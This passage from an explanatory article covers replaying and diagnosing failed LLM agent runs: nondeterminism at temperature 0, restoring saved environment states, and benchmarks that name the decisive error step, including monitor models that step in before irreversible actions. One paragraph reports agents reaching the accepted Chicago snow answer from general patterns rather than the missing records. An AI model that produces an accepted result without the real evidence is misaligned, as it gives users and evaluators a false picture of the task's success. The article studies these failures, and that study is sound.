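The model is another source of variation. Luan and colleagues studied 536 failed runs by teams of agents, with the model's temperature set to 0, which should make it always choose the most probable token. Rerunning from the beginning reproduced the same failure only 68% of the time, and replaying from the faulty step raised this to 81%. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 failed at least once. Shah attributes such variation partly to rounding differences that depend on how a provider's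 servers group requests. A model on the developer's own machine, handling one request at a time with a fixed random seed, replayed exactly.

A rerun can also succeed without fixing the original problem. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, and they failed because the web pages they extracted lacked the weather records. In a complete rerun, they gave the accepted answer, 30%, but acknowledged relying on general historical patterns instead of the records.

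Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that replays can differ from the original run even without a language model. They restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, and continued each with a fixed sequence of actions. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the random number generator's position, and restoring it removed every difference. Copies of the same saved state all agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report how often an unedited replay matches the original run. Where exact replay is impossible, as it may be with hosted models, researchers need enough repeated runs to compare success rates.

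### Finding the decisive mistake automatically

Replaying every step of a long run is expensive, so researchers have tried asking language models to name the step that mattered. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a benchmark for this called Who&When. It contains failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Write Z = 1 for a failed run and Z = 0 for a successful one. Step t is a decisive error if

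Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

and if several steps qualify, the earliest counts. The researchers did not run these corrections. Three experts judged them from the logs, which took about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The best automatic methods named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%.

Scores have since risen. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) lists the best published step accuracies as 52% for the benchmark's automatically generated systems and 28% for its hand-built one. It also shows that such scores can be misleading, since a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of customer-service runs.

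That rule works because many of these agents gave up, and the labels mark the point where they stopped. Naagarajan and Streif used replay to look for a decisive step, defined as an action that put the goal out of reach, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. The share was 36% for airline tasks and 2% for retail. By this definition, if the airline doesn't allow a second change, the decisive step in the rebooking run would be the booking at step 9, not the misreading at step 3.

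Other methods do not require a single answer. *SIRCA* (2026) can return several root causes, and *FALAT* (2026) distinguishes a root cause from steps that pass on an earlier error. In the rebooking run, step 3 would be the root cause, and step 8 would pass the error on to the passenger.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, score a diagnosis by whether it works. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step, and the original agent then continues from there five times. The score is

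success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action replayed

The best of 13 models scored 51.3 percentage points on 62 failures in a simulated online shop, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model. Replaying the original action from a random step succeeded 27.7% of the time. The score subtracts such successes, which would otherwise count as repairs. Always choosing the last step worked poorly here, reducing the score of one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, from 45.2 to 28.1.

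Canale and Soulis also had five models watch the same runs step by step, without knowing how they would end. Each could replace one action just before the agent did something irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol's interventions raised the success rate of the failing runs by 30.6 points, compared with 45.2 when it diagnosed them afterwards. It often stepped in early to make the agent read something, so the agent could still make its mistake later. The other three models that did both tasks showed no clear difference between them.
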